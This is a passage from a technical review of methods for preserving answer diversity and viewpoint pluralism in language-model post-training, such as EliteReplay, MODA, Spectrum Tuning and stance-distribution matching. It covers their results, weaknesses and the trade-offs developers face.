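ReDiPO recovered between 55% and 72% of the difference in answer count between the post-trained model and the base model. The base model's count probably includes some answers nobody would want. DivPO changed the count by 0%, −6% and −4% in the three models. Directly asking the post-trained models for diverse answers also fell well short of ReDiPO. ReDiPO's effect on quality was modest but uneven. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions such as length limits, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 68.4%, while Olmo's rose slightly. Compliance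 with harmful requests fell slightly in all three models, but the differences were within the margin of error.

These are single runs, but the same large effect in three model families is fairly convincing. The rewriting step is a weak point. In a small check, human readers found that it kept the subject of the original response at least partly in 93% of cases for Olmo but only 70% for Qwen. This step could be a bigger problem for viewpoints than for monsters, because an argument can keep its subject and still lose its force when an assistant rewrites it politely. A reward model biased against an opinion could also filter it out as a bad response.

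### EliteReplay: an archive of distinct solutions

EliteReplay (October 2026) also trains on stored answers from the base model, but it uses MAP-Elites to make sure they differ from one another. Moussa and colleagues cite MAP-Elites and novelty search as the origin of the idea. They tested EliteReplay by training Qwen3.5-4B-Base on 5,000 BIRD questions.

They build the archive before training, from 1,000 of those questions. The base model writes eight queries for each question, and the program keeps those that return the right result. A second language model, the labeller, reads up to 1,000 of these correct queries and compiles a list of 24 general approaches, such as joining tables or nesting one query inside another. The list may include approaches that none of the queries used. A query's approach and structural features determine its cell in the archive for that question.

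The search then tries to fill empty cells. It picks an approach that suits the question but isn't yet in the archive, and a stored query to serve as a parent, preferably one that takes a different approach. The base model sees the question, the parent and a description of the target approach, and writes a new query. If the query is correct, it goes into the cell for the approach it actually uses, even if the prompt requested another. If that cell already holds a query, the new one replaces it only if it is shorter. Each question gets eight rounds of eight attempts. Classical MAP-Elites relies on random mutation, which would usually break a query. Using the base model instead is an advantage because it can make purposeful changes.

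The search produced 72,000 queries, of which 38,139 were correct, and raised the number of occupied cells from 1,132 to 2,708. Moussa and colleagues selected 1,500 queries for the final archive, covering 780 questions. During training, every step combines a GRPO update with a replay loss:

L = (1 − μ) L_GRPO + μ L_replay.

The replay loss is the average of −log π per token over 128 archived queries, so it falls as the model assigns those queries higher probability. With μ = 0.05, GRPO still has most of the weight. After training, the model does not need the archive.

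The baselines were plain GRPO and three methods meant to preserve variety or raise pass@k. MaxRL gives more weight to hard questions, SetPO rewards an answer for widening the range of meanings in its group, and DPH-F is the forward-KL version of DPH-RL. All five methods ran for 100 training steps on the same questions. In the table, each figure under "best baseline" is the highest among the four baselines.

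| Measure | Base model | Best baseline | EliteReplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, BIRD | 25.3% | 56% | 52.5% |
| Pass@128, BIRD | 73.6% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| Base model's correct strategies kept, BIRD | 100% | 39% | 62% |
| Base model's correct strategies kept, Spider | 100% | 37% | 60% |
| Both readings of an ambiguous question | 37.0% | 14.2% | 27.0% |

On BIRD, the four baselines kept between 34% and 39% of the base model's correct strategies, so the remedies among them hardly improved on GRPO in this respect. EliteReplay kept 62%, which is better than it looks because even the base model would not score 100% if sampled again. A strategy that the base model uses once in 128 attempts has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 128. The test questions were also new to the model trained with EliteReplay, so it had kept a range of approaches that it could apply beyond the 780 questions in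 the archive, which held only about two queries for each.

The last row of the table comes from AmbiQT, a set of questions with two valid interpretations. For example, "the average earnings across all poker players" could mean an average to compute from individual earnings or one already stored in the database. In 128 samples, GRPO covered both readings for only 4.2% of questions. EliteReplay reached 27.0%, against 14.2% for the best baseline, but the untrained base model reached 37.0%. This is the closest any of these tests comes to measuring whether a model can serve people who want different things, and even the best method lost about a quarter of the original coverage. (An assistant could also ask which reading the user meant.)

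Moussa and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from replay and how much from the MAP-Elites search. They built a second archive of the same size by plain sampling from the base model, with the same budget of 72,000 queries. GRPO alone produced 3.0 distinct correct strategies per question in 128 samples. Replaying the plainly sampled archive raised this to 7.4, and replaying the MAP-Elites archive raised it to 9.1. Replay accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement, so a developer who can't define approaches in advance could still get most of the benefit. When the model trained on the MAP-Elites archive before GRPO, with no replay during GRPO, the number fell back to 3.0.

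Some of the advantage on strategy counts may come from how the strategies were counted. Moussa and colleagues used a separate parser instead of the labeller, but both the parser and the archive cells use features such as joins and subqueries. The AmbiQT results are safer evidence because they depend only on what the queries return. The study also covers only one 4-billion-parameter model, trained only on SQL. Building the archive takes a lot of compute, since it requires generating 72,000 queries, about 70% of the number of answers GRPO samples in 100 steps, and using the labeller to classify the correct ones.

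The comparison also retested DPH-F, which did poorly. On BIRD, its pass@128 was between 68% and 69%, about the same as GRPO's and below the base model's. One likely reason is that the preservation set was small. Moussa and colleagues included a question only if the base model answered it correctly eight times out of eight and then once more, which left 301 of the 5,000 questions. Li et al. had started from an instruction-tuned model that solved more problems reliably, so their method had more examples to rehearse.

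### Several modes in one model

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) creates something like niches within a single model, which can't contain separate subpopulations but can behave differently under different instructions. Its method, MODA, assigns the model one of six numbered roles in the system prompt, with a line such as "You are role 3", and trains it to answer the same request differently in each role. The paper attributes the idea to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents develop different behaviours by competing.

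Each answer earns a quality reward. If its quality passes a threshold for that prompt, it also earns a diversity reward equal to its distance from the most similar answer by another role. The threshold is somewhat above the quality of the worst of five answers from the starting model. Penalties discourage excessive length, changes of language and mentions of the role number. The roles start with no assigned content, so training determines what each one does. When given no role number, the model is meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

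This separation is appealing because factual questions don't need varied answers. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades before training and 40 after. Across four tests of creative writing and scientific ideas, average embedding distance rose from 0.164 to 0.419, compared with 0.271 for DivPO and 0.312 for the more varied of two DARLING models. An earlier workshop version of *Forty Shades of Blue* reported a gain of only 29.1% in embedding diversity.

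However, MODA trains on embedding distance, which gives it an advantage on that measure. On a separate classifier's measure of difference, it nearly tied with the same DARLING model, scoring 0.482 to DARLING's 0.477. In the test that asked for future research ideas, embedding distance hardly changed.

With written reasoning switched on, the distance between answers to the same open-ended chat request reached 0.909 (a similarity of about 0.09). Artificial Hivemind reports similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between responses to unrelated prompts. The embedding models may differ, but answers to the same question shouldn't be that far apart. On NoveltyBench in the same setting, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. For the chat requests, the paper's quality figure is accuracy on general tests, measured without a role number, so it doesn't show whether the varied answers were good.

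One printed example suggests that the roles are less independent than the scores imply. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the untrained model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six samples. The six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

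The same experiments retested two rival methods, DivPO and DARLING, and both increased variety. DivPO also raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on general tests from 62.9% to 66.2%, a much better result than Samuel and colleagues got. With DARLING, accuracy barely changed, at 62.7%, when training used the method's original prompts, but it fell to 57.9% with MODA's prompts. These conflicts are hard to resolve because each group used its own models, prompts and settings, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

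### Variety that the measures miss

A more basic objection is that most of these methods preserve only what their measure detects. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested this with two patterns in stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Variety in both collapsed even after training designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies the reward's implicit preferences for certain patterns.

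A diversity bonus wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Ten stories with different heroes, countries and centuries would have varied words and distant embeddings, but they could all still begin with a quiet morning and end in reconciliation. If the reward model scores reconciliation slightly higher, the easiest way to increase both rewards is to vary the setting and keep the ending.

Measures of diversity can also give conflicting results. The wording of the Olmo 3 stories became more varied as their embeddings moved closer together. Karouzos and colleagues found that the stories' contradiction scores stayed above 1, meaning they still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. A method that improves one of these measures may leave the others unchanged.

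*Narrative Flattening* (2026) criticizes work on words and embeddings for not specifying which properties of a story are worth keeping, and proposes measuring themes, emotional movement and style directly. That would help, but it has the same problem as MAP-Elites, which protects only the features its user thought to include. *Creative Priming* (2026) trains a separate primer to prompt the model that writes the responses, without changing that model, so that training doesn't reinforce particular responses. Its rewards still depend on measures of creativity and diversity, which may also have blind spots.

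The workshop result weakens the creative-writing claims for DARLING, DivPO, ReDiPO and MODA more than it weakens the claims for EliteReplay, which counts the strategies that matter in its domain. No one has an equivalent of an SQL parser for viewpoints, so a developer who rewarded distance between answers to a political question could get six answers that express the same opinion in different styles.

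In the table, retests are cases where researchers trained another group's method as a baseline for their own.

| Method | What it preserves | Test domain | Gain | Cost | Independent retests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING | Good answers that a classifier considers different | Chat, creative writing, mathematics | 5.49 different answers, against 2.08 after GRPO (8B model) | A trained classifier that compares every pair of answers | One: more variety, but lower accuracy with one set of prompts |
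| Differential smoothing | Correct answers the model rarely gives | Countdown, mathematics | 0.5 to 6.7 points of pass@64 over GRPO in mathematics | Two extra settings to tune | None in these trials |
| DivPO | Unusual responses with high rewards | Invented people, stories | 54% distinct details, against 8.5% after DPO | A scored pool of responses for each prompt; lower quality at high ρ | Two: one found no gain, one a clear gain |
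| DPH-RL | The starting model's usual answers to problems it solves reliably | SQL, mathematics | 84% to 86% pass@16 on Spider, against 81% after GRPO | Eight samples per problem before training | One: about the same pass@128 as GRPO on BIRD |
| ReDiPO | Ideas from the base model, rewritten by the post-trained one | Open-ended chat and creative prompts | 134%, 33% and 44% more different answers | Sampling, rewriting and filtering, then up to 5 GPU hours; weaker instruction following in Llama | None in these trials |
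| EliteReplay | Distinct correct strategies from the base model | SQL | 62% of strategies kept on BIRD, against 34% to 39% | About 70% more sampled answers, and a labelling model | None in these trials |
| MODA | Differences between six numbered roles | Chat, creative writing, scientific ideas | Embedding distance of 0.419, against 0.164 before training | A reward model and one answer per role; lower quality on some tests | None in these trials |

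## Experiments on training toward one viewpoint and keeping others available

Researchers can use questions whose answers are already labeled by viewpoint, so they do not have to sort free text. They can then train a model toward one side and check whether it can still express the other.

### Training a model toward one side

Dierking and colleagues did this with CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's work. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible, which separates people who want predictability from people who tolerate uncertainty. The other five dimensions concern hierarchy, individualism, competition, long-term thinking and indulgence.

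For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each pole, for a total of twelve copies. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They tested the models on questions left out of training, which included every question about work and family.

The default score is the share of questions on which the model picks the answer matching the pole it was trained toward when the prompt names no viewpoint. A question counts toward steerability only if the model picks the right answer both when told to follow one pole and when told to follow the other. It counts toward recognition only if the model, given a description of each pole, picks the answer that fits it. Random guessing would score about 25% on steerability and recognition, and a model that always gave the same answer would score zero. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1.

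| Stage | Default on the trained pole | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After SFT toward one pole | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The default moved to the trained pole early in the first pass through the data, and steerability and recognition then fell close to zero. The results were the same for work and family, so the model had learned a general leaning, not just the answers to particular questions.

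The multiple-choice format exaggerates the loss. Late in training, the models almost never chose the opposing answer from a list when told to, but they could still write in its favour. A judge model rated their free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and 7 fully expressed the requested view. The average was 6.28 before training. After SFT, it was 5.12 for requests to take the opposing view, about half as far above the balanced score. The free-text result matters more for an assistant that mostly writes prose.

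The DPO results show that a model's default responses and its steerability can change separately. With a strong KL penalty (β = 2), the default responses collapsed almost completely onto one viewpoint, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80%. With a weak penalty (β = 0.05), steerability and recognition both fell below 25%.

The RLHF results are harder to interpret. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster when the penalty was weaker, but in free text, the final models trained with weak penalties were more steerable, averaging 5.38 at β = 0.001 and 4.31 at β = 0.1. This is possibly because the penalty compared only the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, so it didn't constrain the rest of the model's behaviour. At β = 0.1, the models assigned only 13% of their probability to the two answer letters, and about three in ten free-text answers were malformed. Some of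 the apparent loss of steerability may therefore be due to general damage to the models. Such damage doesn't explain the SFT result, because steerability was also below 1% in the six SFT models that still assigned at least 80% of their probability to the letters.

Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on some of the reward model's training questions. At β = 0.001, the default reached 93% when a quarter of the labels favoured the other pole, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55:45 split it reached only 70%, although the formula for the best policy predicts near-certainty for a 55% majority at such a low β. Errors in the reward models explain much of this difference. Averaged over the published figures, the reward models trained on the 55:45 labels scored the majority's answer higher on only about two thirds of the questions, and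 the policy largely followed those scores.

This training is artificial because every SFT example favoured one pole, and nothing else in the data rewarded the model for following other instructions. Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration once, and they don't claim that the results describe released models, whose training combines many aims. The experiments show that one-sided training can reduce steerability, but they don't measure how much ordinary post-training reduces it.

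### Inaccessible or erased?

A model might fail to express a view because it can no longer identify the view's implications, or because it can identify them but doesn't follow the instruction. Most steering failures occurred on questions where recognition also failed, which points to the first explanation. Dierking and colleagues therefore continued training the twelve Llama models from the SFT experiment, using only recognition questions about both poles.

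After a few updates, recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the model's default mostly stayed on the trained pole. Steerability also reached 93% to 94% on work and family, which the training still did not include. Free-text responses to requests for either pole scored 6.63, higher than before any training.

Each run used only 219 to 254 questions, hardly enough to teach a model from scratch how a collectivist would handle a conflict at work. More likely, the model still had the knowledge, and the training restored the connection between a description of a viewpoint and the answer that fits it. The opposing view had therefore become inaccessible rather than erased, which fits the models' ability to argue for it in prose.

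It is less clear that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues point out that recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may directly improve performance on the other. When they repeated the experiment with Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree, SFT toward one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. If steering failed because recognition failed, recognition should have fallen too. The initial recognition rate was also worse than guessing, so the test may partly measure how a model handles an unusual prompt.

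Recognition training raised steerability on the political questions to 66%, well above the starting level but far from complete. It also had side effects in some of the CDEval models. One lost most of its trained default, and another gave usable free-text answers only 21% of the time.

Researchers could separate recovery from new learning by training a model in the same way on an invented value system it had never encountered. If steerability rose just as fast, the speed of recovery would not be evidence that the knowledge had survived. The distinction between inaccessible and erased views matters to developers, who can retrain a model, but makes no practical difference to people using a finished assistant.

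### Setting how often each perspective appears

Recognition training makes the other view available on request but leaves the default narrow. Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to widen the default. For a given prompt, the developer specifies a target distribution q over perspectives. If p is the distribution of perspectives in the model's responses, training maximizes

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − κ KL(p ‖ q),

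where κ is the strength of the new penalty. (The paper writes it as 1/η.)

The first two terms equal a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\* is the best policy under ordinary RLHF. This divergence has two parts:

KL(π ‖ π\*) = KL(p ‖ p\*) + Σ p(s) KL(π(·|s) ‖ π\*(·|s)).

The first part compares how often each perspective s appears, with p\* as the mix under π\*. The second part compares the responses within each perspective. Since the new penalty depends only on p, changing the responses within a perspective brings no benefit, and the second part is zero at the optimum. This proves the main theorem, that the method changes only how often each perspective appears. If ordinary RLHF favours one religious answer over another, the new method favours it by the same ratio.

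The best mix of perspectives is then

p(s) ∝ p\*(s)^(1−α) q(s)^α, with α = κ/(β + κ).

In the earlier example, 55% of people prefer A to B, the reference model gives both equally often, and β = 0.05. After ordinary RLHF, the model gives A 98% of the time. With a target of 55:45, the new penalty lowers this to 89% if κ = 0.05 and to 64% if κ = 0.45.

Dierking and colleagues also prove that, with κ fixed, no perspective in the target disappears as β approaches zero. How much this protects a minority depends on κ. In the example, B keeps 34% of the responses if κ = 0.45 but only 1.5% if κ = 0.05.

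The practical version, stance-distribution matching (SDM), pools responses across prompts because estimating p for each prompt would take many samples. One judge model identifies the prompts that involve the chosen dimension, and another rates each response on a seven-point scale between the poles. Training then moves the pooled ratings towards the target.

The theorems don't cover this version, and a model can satisfy a pooled target while giving one-sided answers to every question. For example, it could always advise people to defer to their boss and to challenge their doctor. The pooled ratings would be balanced, but someone with a question about their boss would never see the other view. Dierking and colleagues argue that pooling is the more natural target because the model doesn't have to change its stance when someone repeats a question. That consistency is an advantage, but it reduces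 the variety of answers to any one question.

Two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tested SDM. In the first, the reward favoured competition while SDM applied a target to the model's stances on hierarchy. The probability of choosing the competitive answer rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence between the model's stances and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the reward favoured indulgence and the target applied to individualism. The probability of choosing the indulgent answer rose from 82% to 91%, and the KL divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

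These results are preliminary. The same judge supplied the training signal and measured the stances, and Dierking and colleagues leave open whether SDM preserves steerability. Both targets gave no weight to the middle of the scale, where the judge places answers that seriously consider both sides. In the second run, the share of answers rated in the middle fell from 24% to 14%. With such a target, SDM gains distributional pluralism partly by discouraging the balanced answers that Overton pluralism requires.

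### The case that moral reasoning doesn't need diversity

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, expected training methods that preserve variety to do better on moral questions, because these questions often have several defensible answers. Their results suggested the opposite.

The experiments used MoReBench, which scores answers against criteria written by people, such as whether an answer weighs the interests of those affected and gives advice someone could act on. The score is the weighted share of desirable criteria that an answer meets, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones. One part consists of everyday dilemmas, and the other requires reasoning within a named ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. To make training affordable, the researchers trained a small judge model to imitate GPT-5's grading.

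They compared FlowRL with four methods that maximize reward: GRPO, its variant DAPO, PPO (a standard algorithm for RLHF) and REINFORCE++. FlowRL aims to give each response a probability proportional to e^(r/τ), where τ sets how evenly it spreads the probability. It minimizes the KL divergence from the policy to that target, which is equivalent to maximizing

E[r] + τ · entropy.

FlowRL's objective is therefore also a form of reward maximization, with an entropy bonus added. The table gives the scores for a single answer.

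| Method | Dilemmas, Qwen2.5-7B | Dilemmas, Llama-3.1-8B | Theories, Qwen2.5-7B | Theories, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

DAPO did best in every column, so a method doesn't need to match a distribution to score well. But FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column and REINFORCE++ in three of the four. With Qwen on the dilemmas, the gap between DAPO and GRPO was almost twice the gap between DAPO and FlowRL, so other differences between the algorithms may matter more than whether they match a distribution. FlowRL may also be a poor representative of methods that preserve variety, because it concentrated on one of four equally good regions in Sinha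 and colleagues' grid test.

A more serious problem is that the judge grades each answer separately. Suppose two models each answer a dilemma ten times, and every answer scores 0.7. One model always recommends the same course of action, while the other recommends each of two defensible courses five times. Both models get the same score, and averaging over eight answers, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues also did, wouldn't distinguish them either. Because the scores don't measure whether a viewpoint is missing, they don't show that alignment can do without diversity.

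The paper does compare answers with one another in two other analyses. The first plotted embeddings of 500 high-scoring responses per question. In the six examples shown, responses to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while responses to moral dilemmas gathered mostly in one. The plots used t-SNE, which can distort the distances between clusters. Embeddings can also place opposite recommendations close together if both discuss the same people and trade-offs.

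The second analysis used a dilemma in which a brand has sent a fashion blogger a poor-quality dress and offers career opportunities in return for a positive review. Models trained with DAPO, REINFORCE++ and FlowRL each produced two answers, and all six recommended writing an honest but constructive review and speaking to the brand privately.

These answers converged, but that doesn't mean people would. The criteria reward weighing trade-offs and giving practical advice, so a diplomatic compromise can score well almost by design. None of the six answers recommended posting nothing at all or taking the deal for the sake of the career, though some people would defend either choice. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, another account of the study, concludes more narrowly that the results don't imply that diversity is unimportant, and that the need for methods that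 preserve it depends on which answers the evaluator rewards.

The benchmark's section on ethical theories is closer to a test of steerability, because the model has to follow a named viewpoint. Reward training raised every score in this section, which suggests that rewarding several viewpoints in training can improve steerability. But the evidence is weak, because the small judge agreed with GPT-5 only 69% of the time here, compared with 87% on the dilemmas.

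### Training on the spread of people's answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested steerability in released models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In a typical task, the model saw several of one person's survey answers and had to predict the next. Instruction tuning lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons with the base models and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, which also included examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The loss therefore seems specific to tasks where the model has to set aside its usual answer.

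This supports Dierking and colleagues' findings outside their artificial setting, although it combines the effects of all training after the base model. It is also consistent with Mahbub and colleagues' finding that a chat model beat its base model at predicting a group's most common answer, because predicting one person's views is a different task.

Spectrum Tuning uses the same kind of loss as SFT, but the data contain many valid answers to each task. Each training sequence has a description of the task followed by answers from one source, such as one person's survey responses, in random order. The model learns to predict each answer. If 70% of people say yes, the average loss is

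−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. For the first answer, the model has only the description to go on, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything people might say. For later answers, it can use the earlier ones to work out whose views it is predicting.

The table gives averages over the three model families on tasks from sources that were not in the training data. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance from the target distribution, which is usually the distribution of people's actual answers. The last column counts the distinct valid answers in 100 attempts when the model is given only a description of the task.

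| Model | Divergence from the target | Distinct valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 0.069 | 36.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the instruction-tuned model | 0.069 | 33.4 |

The last row is further evidence that post-training can make an ability inaccessible without erasing it. The instruction-tuned models had been far worse than the base models at matching distributions, but after Spectrum Tuning they did as well as models that had never been instruction-tuned.

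The resulting models were less useful as assistants. They generally did worse than instruction-tuned models on tests of general ability, and they often ignored requirements such as "in five words". Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that the two goals may conflict enough to require separate models.

Jo trained a single 1-billion-parameter Llama model directly on the answer proportions in Pew surveys. On questions left out of training, the average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Without any training, using one higher temperature for every question lowered the distance to 0.17. Roughly half of the improvement may therefore come from making the answers less concentrated, which requires no knowledge of which views people hold. Training on one topic usually helped with others, and training on politics especially helped with questions about trust in institutions.

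The training also made the model worse at general knowledge questions. In a second experiment, Jo used answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess how 100 people answered a survey question. The model then cut its stories short about a third of the time and left out the punchlines of jokes. These side effects may not be typical, since the model was so small, but they show why a developer should check more than the distribution that training targets.

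*PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) matches responses to human writing in categories defined by language, conversation type, response type and length. During SFT, it gives each category the same total weight, however few examples the category has. This protects rare kinds of conversation, but none of the categories is defined by viewpoint. By default, the method also treats the lowest and highest tenths of human responses on each feature as outside the normal range, so it discourages some styles that people use.

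### Several reward models instead of one

A developer could also represent disagreement in the rewards. An early proposal, MaxMin-RLHF (2024), fits a reward model to each group of people and trains the policy to raise the reward of the group that fares worst. This prevents the majority's preferences from overriding a minority's, but it needs a way to compare rewards between groups.

The earlier Pell Grant example shows why. Mentioning the grant takes one unit of benefit from each person in the 80% majority and gives ten to each person in the 20% minority. If both groups start from zero when the assistant omits the grant, the majority is the worse-off group whenever the assistant mentions it, so the assistant should never mention it. If omission instead counts as a loss of ten units for the minority, the best policy is to mention the grant 91% of the time. The groups' preferences are the same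 in both cases, and comparisons between responses can't show which starting point is right.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models without defining groups of annotators. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer the first response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. A developer can then train a separate policy with each reward model and show users answers from all the policies, let users choose a policy, or sample from the policies in proportion to their weights.

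If 55% of annotators prefer A to B, a single reward model that always sides with the majority has a squared error of 0.45², or about 0.20, in predicting that share. Two models with opposite preferences and weights of 0.55 and 0.45 together have no error. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard in general, so Halpern and colleagues add one model at a time, fitting each to the error that remains. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single model of this kind could achieve. The researchers didn't train policies on these rewards, so it isn't known how much the resulting assistants would differ.

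A calibrated set of models may also fail to match the combinations of views people hold. Suppose half of a population prefers religious answers to secular ones, half prefers less public spending to more, and these are mostly the same people. A set with one religious model that favours more spending and one secular model that favours less would match both splits, but few people would hold either model's combination of views.

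Halpern and colleagues prove that removing extreme reward models, which disagree with the population much more than the best single model does, need not add much error. This is meant to exclude views that almost everyone rejects, but it could also exclude an ordinary minority. Suppose 10% of people disagree with everyone else on every comparison. The majority's reward model disagrees with a random person 10% of the time and the minority's does so 90% of the time, so a cutoff at eight times the lowest disagreement rate removes the minority's model. The squared error without that model is only 0.01, and the remaining set still counts as nearly calibrated.

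### Someone has to choose

Methods that preserve variety among high-reward answers, including fitness sharing and FlowRL, protect a minority view only if the reward model scores it highly. With τ = 1, FlowRL has the same target as preference matching, so a 20% minority keeps its share. Developers usually want to favour high-reward answers more strongly than this, which requires a smaller τ and reduces the minority's share.

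SDM solves this problem by separating the target from the reward, but someone has to decide which disagreements to protect, and any left out are unprotected. In the first SDM run, stances on hierarchy moved towards their target, while the default on competition, which had no target, became almost completely one-sided.

The developer also has to decide how often the model gives each view. In the survey on education spending, 3.9% of respondents said the government should not increase it. If a model chose among the four options in the survey's proportions, a person who asked ten times would have a 67% chance of never seeing that view. If it chose each option equally often, the view would appear in 25% of answers, more than six times its support. A developer who chooses proportional shares must also choose a population to match, since adults in the United States and the model's users around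 the world may hold these views in different proportions.

With steering, developers don't have to set proportions, because the user names the view. They still have to decide which views a model should argue for, and they need to know which ones training has made harder to elicit. Dierking and colleagues could restore the opposing view with a few hundred questions because they had chosen which view to suppress and already had descriptions of it and answers expressing it.
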